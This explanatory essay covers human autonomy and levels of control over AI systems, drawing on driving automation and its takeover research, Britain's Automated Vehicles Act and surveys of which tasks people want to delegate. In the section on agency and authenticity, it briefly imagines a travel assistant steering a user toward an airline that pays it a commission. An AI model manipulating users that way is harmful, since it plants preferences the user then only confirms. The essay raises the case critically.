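# How much control people should keep over AI systems in different uses

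## What human autonomy is and how levels of control are described

People have autonomy when they govern their own lives and choices by values and reasons that are their own. Under many ethical codes for artificial intelligence (AI), designers should preserve human autonomy. The usual way to do this is through human control, which is a person's power to set, approve, change or stop what an AI system does. Control often supports autonomy but is not the same thing, and the codes give little guidance on how much control a particular use needs.

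A woman might tell the AI assistant on her phone to get her to Lisbon on Friday and let it compare the flights, pick one and pay. If a friend's father died the same week, she might write to the friend herself, although the assistant could produce a decent letter in a few seconds. She has equal control over the software in both cases, since she could take over the booking or hand over the letter. Something other than money or quality must explain why she delegates only the booking, because a wrong flight would cost her more than a clumsy sentence, and the assistant may well write the better letter.

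### The European principle and its three arrangements

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* contain an influential statement of respect for human autonomy, the first of their four ethical principles. An expert group wrote the guidelines and presented them on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. Under this principle, people who deal with an AI system should keep full and effective self-determination. The system should not coerce, deceive or manipulate them without justification, and the division of work between person and machine should leave real room for human choice.

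The group describes three arrangements for putting this into practice. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, though the group concedes that this is often neither possible nor desirable. With a human on the loop, people can intervene during the system's design and monitor it in operation. With a human in command, someone oversees all of the system's activity, including its wider effects on society, and decides whether, when and how to use it. The woman with the phone is in command because she has decided that the assistant books travel and does not write to the bereaved. The guidelines include no method for choosing among the arrangements, only the advice that weaker oversight requires more testing and stricter governance.

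Authors also use these labels differently. *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (Formosa, 2021), a philosophical study of robots that interact socially with people, uses "on the loop" for a machine that will act on its own unless a person steps in. Its example is a home robot that calls the emergency services after a fall unless the owner cancels within ten seconds. Under the European wording, a person on the loop might not get that time to cancel. The words "approval" and "veto" avoid the confusion. Approval means that nothing takes effect until a person agrees, and a veto means that the system's choice takes effect unless a person stops it.

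Neither arrangement guarantees that the person really decides. Formosa describes Corti, an AI system that analyses the speech and breathing of people who phone the emergency services and warns the operator of a possible heart attack. The operator chooses whether to act on the warning. But people tend to over-rely on automated systems, which psychologists call automation bias, and an operator who follows every alert without thinking leaves the decision to the system almost as fully as if she had no say. Her control is then only nominal. Control is effective when she can use it in practice, with the time, knowledge and skill to change the outcome. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because an operator who carefully checks every alert from a good system will also agree with it nearly every time.

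### Agency, authenticity and whose values count

Policy documents disagree about what threatens human autonomy. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2023) traces much of this disagreement to two parts of the concept, agency and authenticity. Agency means being able to choose and act effectively, which requires meaningful options as well as ability. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and wishes are their own and not planted by others.

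AI can damage either part of autonomy without affecting the other. When a racially biased algorithm keeps a patient from health care, her wishes may still be entirely her own, but she has lost the chance to act on them. A voter can still choose any candidate after a campaign has targeted her psychological weaknesses, but her reasons for choosing may not be her own. Prunkl cites the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's attempt to manipulate voters as an example of this second kind of damage.

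These problems need different remedies. Giving the passenger of a driverless car authority over most of its functions protects agency, but that kind of authority would not help the voter. A confirmation button has the same limit. If the travel assistant has steered the woman towards wanting the airline that pays it a commission, asking her to approve the booking only confirms a preference that the assistant helped to create.

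Prunkl uses a test of authenticity from the philosopher John Christman, under which a desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. Prunkl therefore argues that observing what users do cannot settle whether a system manipulates them. Researchers would have to give users the chance to reflect and then ask whether they stand by their decisions. This takes much more work than counting clicks, and it assumes that the users' reflection is itself sound.

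Philosophers disagree about that assumption. In procedural theories of autonomy, such as Christman's, only how a person arrives at a choice matters. In Harry Frankfurt's version, which Formosa summarises, people act autonomously when they act on desires that they want to have, whatever those desires are for. Critics object that this test wrongly counts as autonomous a 1950s housewife who sincerely endorses the norm that a wife should obey her husband, because her upbringing left her unable to see anything wrong with it. Substantive theories therefore also require that people act on the right values, or at least on values compatible with their own equal dignity. The drawback is that somebody has to say which values those are.

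The dispute affects design choices. Formosa imagines a robot that detects very strong emotion in its owner's voice and face, and delays a serious command until the owner has calmed down. On a procedural view, this serves autonomy because it protects reflection without changing the content of the command. He also imagines a robot that refuses to help with a crime, on the ground that the owner is not acting on true values. A substantive theorist can say this serves the owner's autonomy, while a proceduralist would see it as restricting the owner's choice, perhaps with full justification. In a commercial product, the manufacturer's employees would presumably decide which values count as true.

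Catriona Mackenzie (2014) describes three dimensions of autonomy, which *Automating Autonomy* (Boro, Lucchini and Lagos, 2025) applies to technology. Self-determination covers the external conditions for making one's own choices, namely liberties and opportunities. Self-governance is the ability to choose in line with one's own commitments and values, which people discover partly by interacting with others. Self-authorization means regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life, which depends partly on recognition from others.

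A recommendation system can weaken self-governance if it narrows what someone sees until she wants only what it offers. Boro and colleagues illustrate a threat to self-authorization with a chatbot that helps people manage chronic disease. A diabetic patient knows from experience how certain foods affect her energy, but the chatbot ignores this and bases its advice only on blood glucose readings. Over time, she may stop treating herself as an authority on her own body, even though nobody has removed an option or instilled a desire in her. The housewife may likewise not feel that the decision is hers to make.

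The dimensions are easier to define than to apply. Boro and colleagues classify Iran's use of traffic cameras to enforce veiling on women drivers as a matter of self-governance, because the women can no longer decide about their own bodies. But by the definitions above, it fits self-determination at least as well. A driver barred from public places for her dress may have no doubt about her own values, but the state has taken away her freedom to follow them.

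### Delegation as an exercise of autonomy

Using AI always means handing over some decisions, so a principle of autonomy that prohibited every handover would prohibit AI altogether. *AI4People*, a 2018 framework by Luciano Floridi and colleagues, notes that people who adopt AI give up decisions willingly, whereas in medicine autonomy is most often threatened when patients lose decisions involuntarily because they lack the mental capacity to make them.

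Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared six sets of AI principles, four of which name autonomy explicitly, and drew from them a model they call "meta-autonomy" or "decide-to-delegate". In this model, people should keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves. They may hand over the others when something such as efficacy outweighs the loss of control, provided they can take the decision back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Floridi and Cowls add that people need some understanding of how the AI would act in their place when they choose who decides. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, quotes an interviewee who illustrates this kind of delegation with a walking robot. Its operator does not choose where each foot lands, but has decided to be comfortable with the machine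 choosing.

On this view, delegation (choosing to let a system do or decide something on one's behalf) is one way a person exercises autonomy. Floridi and Cowls still treat it as giving up control for the sake of something else, but Formosa thinks it need not reduce autonomy. He describes Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around unaided and would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. A robot that finds its own way to the kitchen lets her have the tea and keep reading. A robot she had to steer by remote control would give her more control but less autonomy, because she would have to spend the afternoon steering it instead of reading.

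Formosa does not extend this to everything. If a robot chooses whom its owner will date, or which school a child will attend, the owner loses autonomy even if she asked for the service and the robot chooses well. For Formosa, the effect on autonomy depends on whether people offload unimportant ends and means, or important ends and the means that are integral to a valuable end. This distinction gives the best answer to the puzzle of the flight and the letter. The woman values being in Lisbon, so any way of getting a ticket will do. But writing to a grieving friend is part of consoling him, so a letter written by the assistant would not be a quicker way of doing the same thing.

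However, someone has to judge which choices are important. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, borrow Charles Taylor's example that limits on religious freedom are a grave matter, while having to stop at a red light hardly counts as a violation of autonomy. Few would dispute that contrast, but suppose someone has thought it over and doesn't care about choosing her own dates. A procedural theorist has little ground for saying that the robot diminishes her autonomy. Formosa's conclusion that it does, whether or not she opted in, seems to require a view about which choices matter in a human life, which is close to a substantive theory of autonomy.

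People can also delegate decisions without deciding to. *AI governance must ask the right questions to protect human autonomy*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, argues that AI can shape which options seem available or relevant, so people may hand over agency without being fully aware of it. The woman who let the assistant book her flight, for example, did not choose to let it leave out the night train. A right to take a decision back is also of little use to someone who can no longer make it, such as a pilot who can switch off the autopilot but has forgotten how to fly. Both Prunkl and Formosa warn that people who routinely hand tasks to machines may lose the competence to do them.

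### Scales of machine autonomy

Engineers use the word "autonomy" differently, to mean a system's capacity to operate without outside control. Laitinen and Sahlgren call this functional autonomy, and a robot vacuum cleaner has it. The European Union's AI Act also uses this sense when it defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy" (quoted in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, 2026). Engineers have graded machine autonomy, or how far a system acts without human involvement, for almost fifty years.

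The best-known scale comes from work on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) judged that full automation was out of reach in such a demanding setting, and described ten levels of control, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Here is how each level applies to one small task, deciding which folder an incoming newsletter belongs in.

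| Level | Division of the work | The newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help | The user reads it and files it |
| 2 | The computer offers all the options | The program lists every folder |
| 3 | It narrows them to a few | It shows three likely folders |
| 4 | It suggests one | It proposes "Newsletters" |
| 5 | It carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It moves the message after a click |
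| 6 | It allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It moves the message after thirty seconds unless the user cancels |
| 7 | It acts, then always informs the person | It moves the message and shows a notice |
| 8 | It acts, and informs the person only if asked | It moves the message and keeps a log |
| 9 | It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It reports only the moves that it rates as doubtful |
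| 10 | It decides everything and ignores the person | It moves the message, with no report and no way to object |

Level 5 requires the user's approval, while level 6 gives the user a veto, so the levels differ in what happens when the user doesn't respond. If the user goes to lunch without responding, the program leaves the message untouched at level 5 but files it at level 6.

The ten lines condense a three-page table, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) revisited in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The original had separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does: asking for options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and reporting on it. Its title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied the levels to whole systems and teams, and Sheridan eventually expressed surprise at how seriously people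 had taken them. The restriction matters even for email, because sorting an inbox involves many steps. A program may delete obvious spam at level 8 but wait for approval before it archives anything from a colleague.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting, and gave each function its own level of automation. An email system acquires information by collecting messages from the user's accounts, and analyses it by estimating which messages are urgent or fraudulent. It decides by picking a folder or a reply, and acts by moving or sending the message.

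Two mail programs show what the split adds. One gathers all the user's mail and ranks it with a sophisticated model, but leaves every decision and action to her. The other does almost no analysis. It follows a rule she wrote and immediately moves anything from a certain shop to the bin without telling her. The second program looks far more autonomous on the ten-level scale because it acts unasked. Yet the first has more influence over what she notices, and she may not know how it ranks her mail. Separate levels let an analyst record that difference, although Johnson and colleagues doubt that levels of any kind can be put in a true order.

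Both scales describe the machine's share of the work. The ethical principle concerns the person's autonomy, which that share does not determine. The bin rule runs at a high level but does not reduce its author's autonomy, since it carries out her own decision. A program that only suggests a reply to each message stays at level 4, but someone who accepts its wording every day, in messages to friends as well as shops, might reasonably wonder how much of the correspondence is hers. The scale that car makers use for driving also grades the machine's share, while the more recent Human Agency Scale starts from how much involvement a task needs from the worker.

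The levels also cover only two parties, the computer and its user. Suppose the mailbox belongs to a recruiter and the program files a job application as spam. The applicant is an affected person, someone who doesn't use the system but whose life its output changes. Lowering the program from level 8 to level 5 would give the recruiter a chance to catch the mistake, but the applicant would still have no say and might never learn of the decision.

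## Driving and in-car assistants

Carmakers and regulators describe driving automation in six levels, numbered 0 to 5, each of which defines the person's role. The levels come from J3016, a standard that SAE International, an engineers' association, first issued in 2014 and revised in 2021.

### What the person does at each level

The names in the table come from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The duties follow *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on NewlyPossible.org.

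| Level | Name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drives, with help on either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Drives, with help on both steering and speed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does not drive, but must take over when the car asks, to keep the trip safe |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does not drive, but may have to take over to reach some destinations, or cannot reach them at all |
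| 5 | Full driving automation | Does not drive, and can reach any destination |

At level 2 the person is still driving, even if the car steers, brakes and accelerates for an hour without a mistake, because she has to watch the road the whole time and correct the car as soon as it makes one. At level 3 she may look away. In Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's copy of SAE's table of roles, she decides when to switch the system on and then becomes its "fallback-ready user", someone who must be able to drive again on request. At level 4 she is a passenger. The car may still ask her to drive, perhaps because her village is outside the area it can handle, but if she sleeps through the request, the only consequence is that she doesn't get home.

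A level of driving automation applies to a feature, and only while that feature is running. The same car can be at level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and at level 2 once the jam clears. Automatic emergency braking has no level of its own because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged, so a car that brakes hard by itself may still be at level 0.

SAE also defines each role by what the system's design expects of the person, regardless of what she does. A driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control is neglecting the role of driver, but she still has it. The levels therefore describe nominal control. Experiments are needed to determine whether people at levels 2 and 3 have effective control, and there were reasons to doubt it long before anyone sold such a car.

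### The handover problem

Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

A driver using level 2 automation has to keep watch. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and people stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time. Plant managers used to make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but it didn't help much because people can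 copy down readings without taking them in.

At Level 3 the driver no longer has to monitor the driving, but this makes taking over harder. An operator who runs a process by hand gradually builds a mental picture of it, made up of predictions and half-formed decisions. Bainbridge notes that in manually run plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once has very little information to go on. Her skills will have faded too. A practised operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct her own adjustments. She also needs more skill than on an ordinary day, because a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong.

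A driver taking over from a self-driving car can see most of what matters through the windscreen, so she can presumably work out what is happening within seconds, but she may have only seconds to do it. To measure how long drivers need, researchers typically put volunteers in a simulator, let the car drive itself, often give them something else to do, and then signal them to take over with a sound, a light or a vibration. Takeover time is the time from that signal, or from the hazard if there is no signal, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

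Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of takeover time with 4,556 participants. Mean takeover times across 520 experimental conditions averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds.

Some of that range reflects differences in urgency. The slowest mean came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where drivers had no need to respond quickly. Mean times averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 in those with little urgency. Zhang and colleagues also found delays that are a concern for systems that let drivers look away from the road. In direct comparisons, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. Having closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, and a purely visual request added 1.41 seconds compared with a sound,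 though only a handful of studies tested either.

In one experiment, drivers took over a full second faster the second time than the first. A good level 3 system might issue two takeover requests a year, so its owner would respond to each one more or less as a beginner. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

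Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow drivers, so a warning timed for the average driver comes too late for many. A very early warning can also fail, because drivers may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. This would improve on a fixed warning time if the prediction were good, but predicting well would be hard for a system that has just reached the limit of what it can handle.

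Drivers who take over quickly can also brake abruptly, swerve and leave smaller safety margins, according to evidence cited in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026), a report on an experiment with smells and sounds as reminders. Bainbridge described similar overshooting in operators who were out of practice. Times from simulators may not carry over to the road, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean time of 1.14 seconds from carmakers' records of 1,143 takeovers.

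Some takeover warnings come too late for the driver to react. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports the time between the takeover request and the moment the car left its lane in tests with two real cars. The average was 0.56 seconds for one car and 0.47 for the other. A driver who was already watching the road might have caught the drift herself, but one who was relying on the warning had almost no chance of correcting it in time.

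### Legal roles under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* distinguishes in law between watching the road and standing ready to take over. A vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it, or its surroundings, with a view to immediate intervention. This excludes level 2 systems, however capable they are. Before authorising a feature as self-driving, the minister must also find that the vehicle can use it to travel safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. The principles for judging safety must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.

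Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", an organisation with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. The person inside may be a "user-in-charge". Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), defines this as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it while the authorised feature is on. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives, even if it runs a red light while they are answering email.

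When the car requires the user-in-charge to take over, it issues a "transition demand", which starts a "transition period". Once that period ends, she loses her immunity for whatever happens next. But the car must also deal safely with a user who fails to respond, and if the harm comes from its failure to do so, she keeps her immunity. If she takes over in time but the car has already put her on course for a collision, she is liable only if her driving falls below what one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. To rely on the immunity in court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and, unless she is relying on the exception for a car that fails to deal safely with an unresponsive user, that the transition period had not ended.

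The length of the transition period matters a great deal, but the Act does not specify it. Ministers must try to ensure that the user-in-charge has enough time to prepare to take control and then take it, and that she can perceive the demand to do so even if she has a disability. The experiments suggest that no single length will be right for everyone. The car's duty to cope with an unanswered demand is the better protection because it does not depend on her reactions. A car that performed this duty perfectly would hardly need her for safety and would be close to level 4.

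The immunity covers only the manner of driving. A user-in-charge still counts as the driver for other purposes, including offences about a driver's condition or qualifications, so she cannot use the feature to get home drunk or without a licence. She is also responsible for tolls, for where she leaves the car parked, and for setting off in a car that is obviously dangerous.

When a feature needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator instead has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the journey. Anyone who uses a vehicle on the road without either a person able to control it or an authorised feature with licensed oversight faces up to two years in prison, or up to life if somebody dies. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation*, a guide by the law firm Ashfords, liability for an accident on an operator-run journey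 will usually lie with the operator, the self-driving entity or possibly an insurer.

The Act became law in May 2024, but its definition of a user-in-charge did not come into force then. The definition shows how Parliament meant to divide responsibility, and drivers can rely on it only once ministers bring it into force.

### Level 3 cars and driverless taxis in late 2026

In September 2026, Uber and the British start-up Wayve launched the UK's first autonomous rides, using electric Ford Mustangs in London with drivers still on board (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*). The drivers were there partly for legal reasons. A permit route for driverless services had opened in May, but the companies instead ran the cars under ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

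If that driver is watching the road and ready to step in, the car is not travelling autonomously in the Act's sense, even if the software could drive alone. The choice of licence therefore determined how much control a person kept, at least for the launch. London's streets are another reason for caution. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) describes them as a medieval maze full of cars, buses, cyclists and jaywalking pedestrians.

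A driverless service that resembles a taxi would also need consent from the licensing authority. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) set out criteria for granting consent, including road danger, congestion, accessibility, passenger safety and dealings with the emergency services. The committee also considered job losses among taxi and private hire drivers.

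It is less clear how level 3 cars are faring. Safe Self Drive's *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Driving Explained (2026 Edition)* (2026), a guide on an anonymous website, said in February that level 3 was stalling with consumers while level 4 taxis were spreading through major cities. That would fit the handover problem, which level 4 avoids, but an anonymous guide is weak evidence of a trend.

### Control of the car and freedom to travel

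Switching from an ordinary taxi to a driverless one doesn't reduce a passenger's control over the driving, but giving up driving her own car does. *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. One is control over driving decisions, such as when to overtake and how hard to brake. The other is the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility, which includes deciding whether to travel, where to and by what route.

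Santoni de Sio and Fossa argue that driving decisions can matter morally. How much room a driver leaves a cyclist, or whether she waves a pedestrian across, expresses her care for other people, and an automated car makes these choices for her. Many people also enjoy driving. Santoni de Sio and Fossa conclude that this kind of driver autonomy favours conditional automation, in which the person and the system share control.

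Mobility, however, is a reason to give the car more control. People whose disability or age prevents them from driving often depend on others for lifts, and can miss out on work, education, medical care and friends as a result. Shared control suits them poorly because they cannot take over from the car. A blind woman travelling alone, for example, could not use a level 3 car. She would need at least level 4 on the journeys she wants to make. People who can drive would also benefit, since they could use the travelling time as they liked and perhaps live further from work.

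Santoni de Sio and Fossa treat the two claims as a real conflict within the SAE framework and hope for new designs that ease it. After the takeover experiments, the two sides look less evenly balanced. While a level 3 feature is on, the car chooses the gap to the cyclist and returns control to the driver mainly when the system cannot cope. She keeps the responsibility of a backup driver but few of the choices that made the driving her own. A driver who cares about those choices would do better with a level 4 car that she can also drive herself when she wants, and the blind passenger could use the same car on any route it covers.

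The cyclist is an affected person with no settings to adjust. Santoni de Sio and Fossa warn that if carmakers let each owner choose how the car behaves in an unavoidable crash, the owners' combined preferences could systematically disadvantage certain groups, such as cyclists or elderly people. They would give the final authority to a public body that represents everyone. They also want the public to have a say on whether it needs driving automation at all. They compare skipping that question to road planners asking citizens about the best route for a new road but never whether they want one.

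### Which functions drivers would hand over

A car's software can also choose music, heat the seats and make phone calls, but no standard like J3016 covers these functions. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026) from Mercedes-Benz, Ulm University and University College London tried to work out how much autonomy drivers would want a function to have, based on its characteristics.

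They began with a two-hour online workshop for six experts, three from universities and three from industry. From its results they defined five levels, separate from SAE's:

- At level 0, the user performs the task without support.
- At level 1, the user performs it with suggestions from the system.
- At level 2, the system performs it after the user approves.
- At level 3, the system performs it unless the user vetoes it.
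- At level 4, the system performs it.

The workshop also produced twelve characteristics for rating a function. Four concern possible harm or benefit: safety risk, increased safety, social risk (such as embarrassment) and privacy. Six describe the task: its urgency, complexity, repetitiveness, duration, relevance and dependence on the situation. The last two are the trust the function requires and its "magicality", meaning how much it surprises and delights the user.

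In an online survey, 126 licensed drivers then chose the level or levels they preferred for each of 14 functions and rated each function on all twelve characteristics. Nearly all of them lived in Germany, and their average age was 31. These were the mean preferred levels:

| Function | Mean preferred level (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Provide a weather update | 2.77 |
| Adapt the ambient light | 2.48 |
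| Provide traffic news | 1.77 |
| Change the driving mode | 1.73 |
| Control navigation | 1.72 |
| Select a parking space | 1.71 |
| Adjust the temperature | 1.66 |
| Adjust the seat | 1.58 |
| Overtake the vehicle ahead | 1.48 |
| Start a phone call | 1.25 |
| Send a text message | 1.15 |
| Change the song | 1.11 |
| Start driving | 1.07 |
| Start a film | 0.53 |

Most averages fall between a suggestion and an approval. Drivers chose approval 534 times and a veto 258 times. Apparently many people do not mind the car doing the work but want to start it themselves.

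On average, these drivers would give the car more say in overtaking than in changing the song, which is odd if danger is their main concern. One possible explanation is that most people simply want to overtake safely, while the choice of a song is a matter of taste. Zepf and colleagues suggest that drivers particularly wanted low levels for functions that are unfamiliar in a car, such as watching a film. Neither explanation is certain, because the survey did not describe any situations, so one driver may have pictured an empty motorway and another a country lane with a tractor on it.

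Across all the functions, higher preferred levels went with lower average ratings for safety risk, social risk and privacy concerns, and with higher ratings for increased safety and magicality. To see which characteristics helped predict preferences, the researchers shuffled each one's ratings in turn and measured how much worse a statistical model then performed. Safety risk mattered most, followed by social risk and increased safety. Shuffling the urgency or repetitiveness ratings made no measurable difference. The drivers stated their preferences before rating the characteristics, so some may have called a function risky partly because they had just refused to hand it over.

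### Predicting the level for a new function

Zepf and colleagues trained five machine-learning models to predict the right level for a new function from a designer's ratings of its characteristics. They trained the models on 70% of the 1,764 combinations of driver and function and tested them on the rest.

They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five levels, which gives rare and common levels equal weight. The F1 score for a level is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the model's predictions of that level that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the drivers' choices of that level that the model predicts.

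The two best models scored 41% and 42%. For comparison, the researchers calculated the score for naming every level every time, a strategy that gives a designer no information. Its recall is perfect, and its precision for each level is the share of test cases in which that level was among the choices. Level 0, for example, was among the choices in 187 of the 530 cases, which gives a precision of 35% and an F1 of 52%. Averaged over the five levels, the strategy scores 37.4%, four or five percentage points below the best models.

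A model given only the function's name, and none of the twelve ratings, scored 42.6%, so the ratings were no more useful for prediction than the name. A name doesn't help with a new function, so the researchers also trained each model on 13 functions and tested it on the fourteenth. Macro-F1 then fell to between 39.1% and 39.7%, compared with 37.5% for predicting every level.

The same models were still fairly good at ranking functions they had not seen. The correlation between the predicted and actual order of the 14 functions was between 0.61 and 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the predictions bunched in the middle: one of the two best models put every function's mean between 1.42 and 2.03, while the actual means ran from 0.51 to 2.81. A designer could use the predictions to learn that drivers are more willing to hand over a weather report than a film, but not to learn what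 a particular driver wants.

The models can do better with functions than with individuals because of where the differences in preference lie. One can think of each answer as a sum:

preferred level = overall average + effect of the function + effect of the person + remainder

The average level across all 14 functions is about 1.6, and the average for the weather update is about 1.2 higher. For a driver who generally prefers half a level less than other people, the predicted level for the weather update is therefore about 2.3. If she chooses 0 because she would rather look out of the window, the remainder is about −2.3.

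Zepf and colleagues found that differences between functions account for 20% of the variance in preferred levels, and differences between people for another 20%. The remaining 60% is a mix of noise and individual preferences for particular functions. These can't be separated because each driver gave a preference for each function only once. Some of the 60% probably comes from people imagining different situations.

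Giving each function the same level of control for every driver can account for at most a fifth of the variation in what these drivers said they wanted. A single setting for the whole car, ranging from cautious to hands-off, could account for another fifth. To match preferences more closely, the car would have to let each driver set functions individually, or learn the driver's habits and risk mistaking them for preferences.

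The researchers also built a design tool in which a designer moves sliders to rate a function on the twelve characteristics and sees the predicted levels change. Nine experts tried it and thought it a useful starting point, but it sometimes recommended strange combinations, such as levels 0, 1 and 4 together. Some of them also pointed out that a designer who sees the prediction while rating the function can adjust the ratings until the tool recommends the level she already wanted.

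Users' preferences cannot settle how much control people should keep over every function, because some functions affect others. A seat heater usually affects only the person using it, so she can reasonably choose any level of control she likes. Overtaking also affects the people in the oncoming car, and a text message affects the person who receives it. Asking how much control people should keep over "the car" therefore lumps together functions that need different answers from different people. For a similar reason, SAE assigns levels to features rather than whole cars, and British ministers must authorise each self-driving feature for particular places and circumstances. Even a single function may need more than one answer, since a driver who is happy to let the car overtake on an empty motorway may want to decide for herself behind a cyclist on a narrow road.

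## Surveys of which tasks people want to keep

One way to decide how much control people should keep is to ask them. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, proposed that whether someone will delegate a task to AI depends on their motivation for doing it, its difficulty, the risk, and their trust in the system. They found that people strongly preferred to keep the AI in a supporting role and that trust had the closest link with willingness to delegate, according to the summary in *Delegating or Doing?* (2026). Two later surveys, one about paid work and the other mostly about everyday life, asked about AI that could do a whole task by itself.

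### What workers would hand over

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025, *Future of Work with AI Agents*) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. They took 844 computer-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, such as analysing credit data to judge the risk of a loan. Workers rated only tasks they had done themselves. They first described their work aloud in a short recorded interview. For each task, they then said how much they enjoyed it and how much they would worry about their job if an AI could do it. Finally, they rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Asking in this order gave workers some of the reflection that Prunkl's test of authenticity requires. The resulting database is called WORKBank.

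Shao and colleagues count an average answer above 3 as a positive attitude to automation, and 46.1% of the tasks met that threshold. Few tasks drew strong feelings either way, with 7.1% averaging 4 or more and 6.2% averaging 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or feared losing their jobs over, though both correlations were weak (−0.28 and −0.22). In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had a positive average. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added "No content creation."

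Some of the results for single tasks are strange. Tax preparers gave scheduling appointments with clients the maximum score of 5, which is plausible. But the lowest score, 1.50, went to tracing lost baggage (rated by ticket agents) and contacting potential vendors (rated by logistics analysts), below the 1.60 that editors gave to writing stories and articles. It would be surprising if people cared more about tracing baggage than about writing.

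Noise is the likely explanation. Shao and colleagues collected 7,016 ratings before they dropped occupations with too few respondents, so the average task had about eight ratings at most. In an appendix, they fit a model that allows for each worker's background and attitudes, then splits the remaining variance into a part between tasks (0.066) and a part within them (1.254). The share that comes from the task is:

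0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254) = 0.05

So the choice of task accounts for about 5% of that variance, compared with the 20% that Zepf and colleagues found for functions in a car. With eight ratings, the random error in a task's average has a variance of about 1.254 / 8 = 0.157, more than twice the real variance between tasks. A ranking of single tasks is therefore mostly noise, but averages over many tasks, like the one for the arts, are less noisy.

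Shao and colleagues also ran the model on 238 tasks where workers agreed with each other and their average rating was far from the overall mean. The task's share rose to 40%. But selecting tasks this way would raise the share even if the ratings were very noisy, so the increase isn't very reassuring.

### The four zones of desire and capability

Shao and colleagues also recruited 52 AI experts, at least two of whom rated how well current systems could do each task. Combining their ratings with the workers' wishes gives four zones:

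| Zone | Workers' desire for automation | AI capability | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "Green Light" | High | High | 43.1% |
| Automation "Red Light" | Low | High | 31.6% |
| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% |
| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.6% |

About 56% of tasks fall in the high-desire zones, more than the 46.1% with a positive average, so the zones evidently use a slightly lower cut-off.

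The Red Light zone matters most for human control because it contains tasks that the AI could do but workers would rather it didn't. In the Low Priority zone, a person has to do the work anyway because the AI can't.

Shao and colleagues matched these tasks to start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, and found that 41.0% of the matches fell in the Red Light and Low Priority zones. They call this a critical mismatch between investment and workers' wishes. But those two zones contain 44.2% of the tasks, so start-ups that picked tasks at random would have had a similar share of matches there. Investors therefore seem to be ignoring what workers want rather than working against it.

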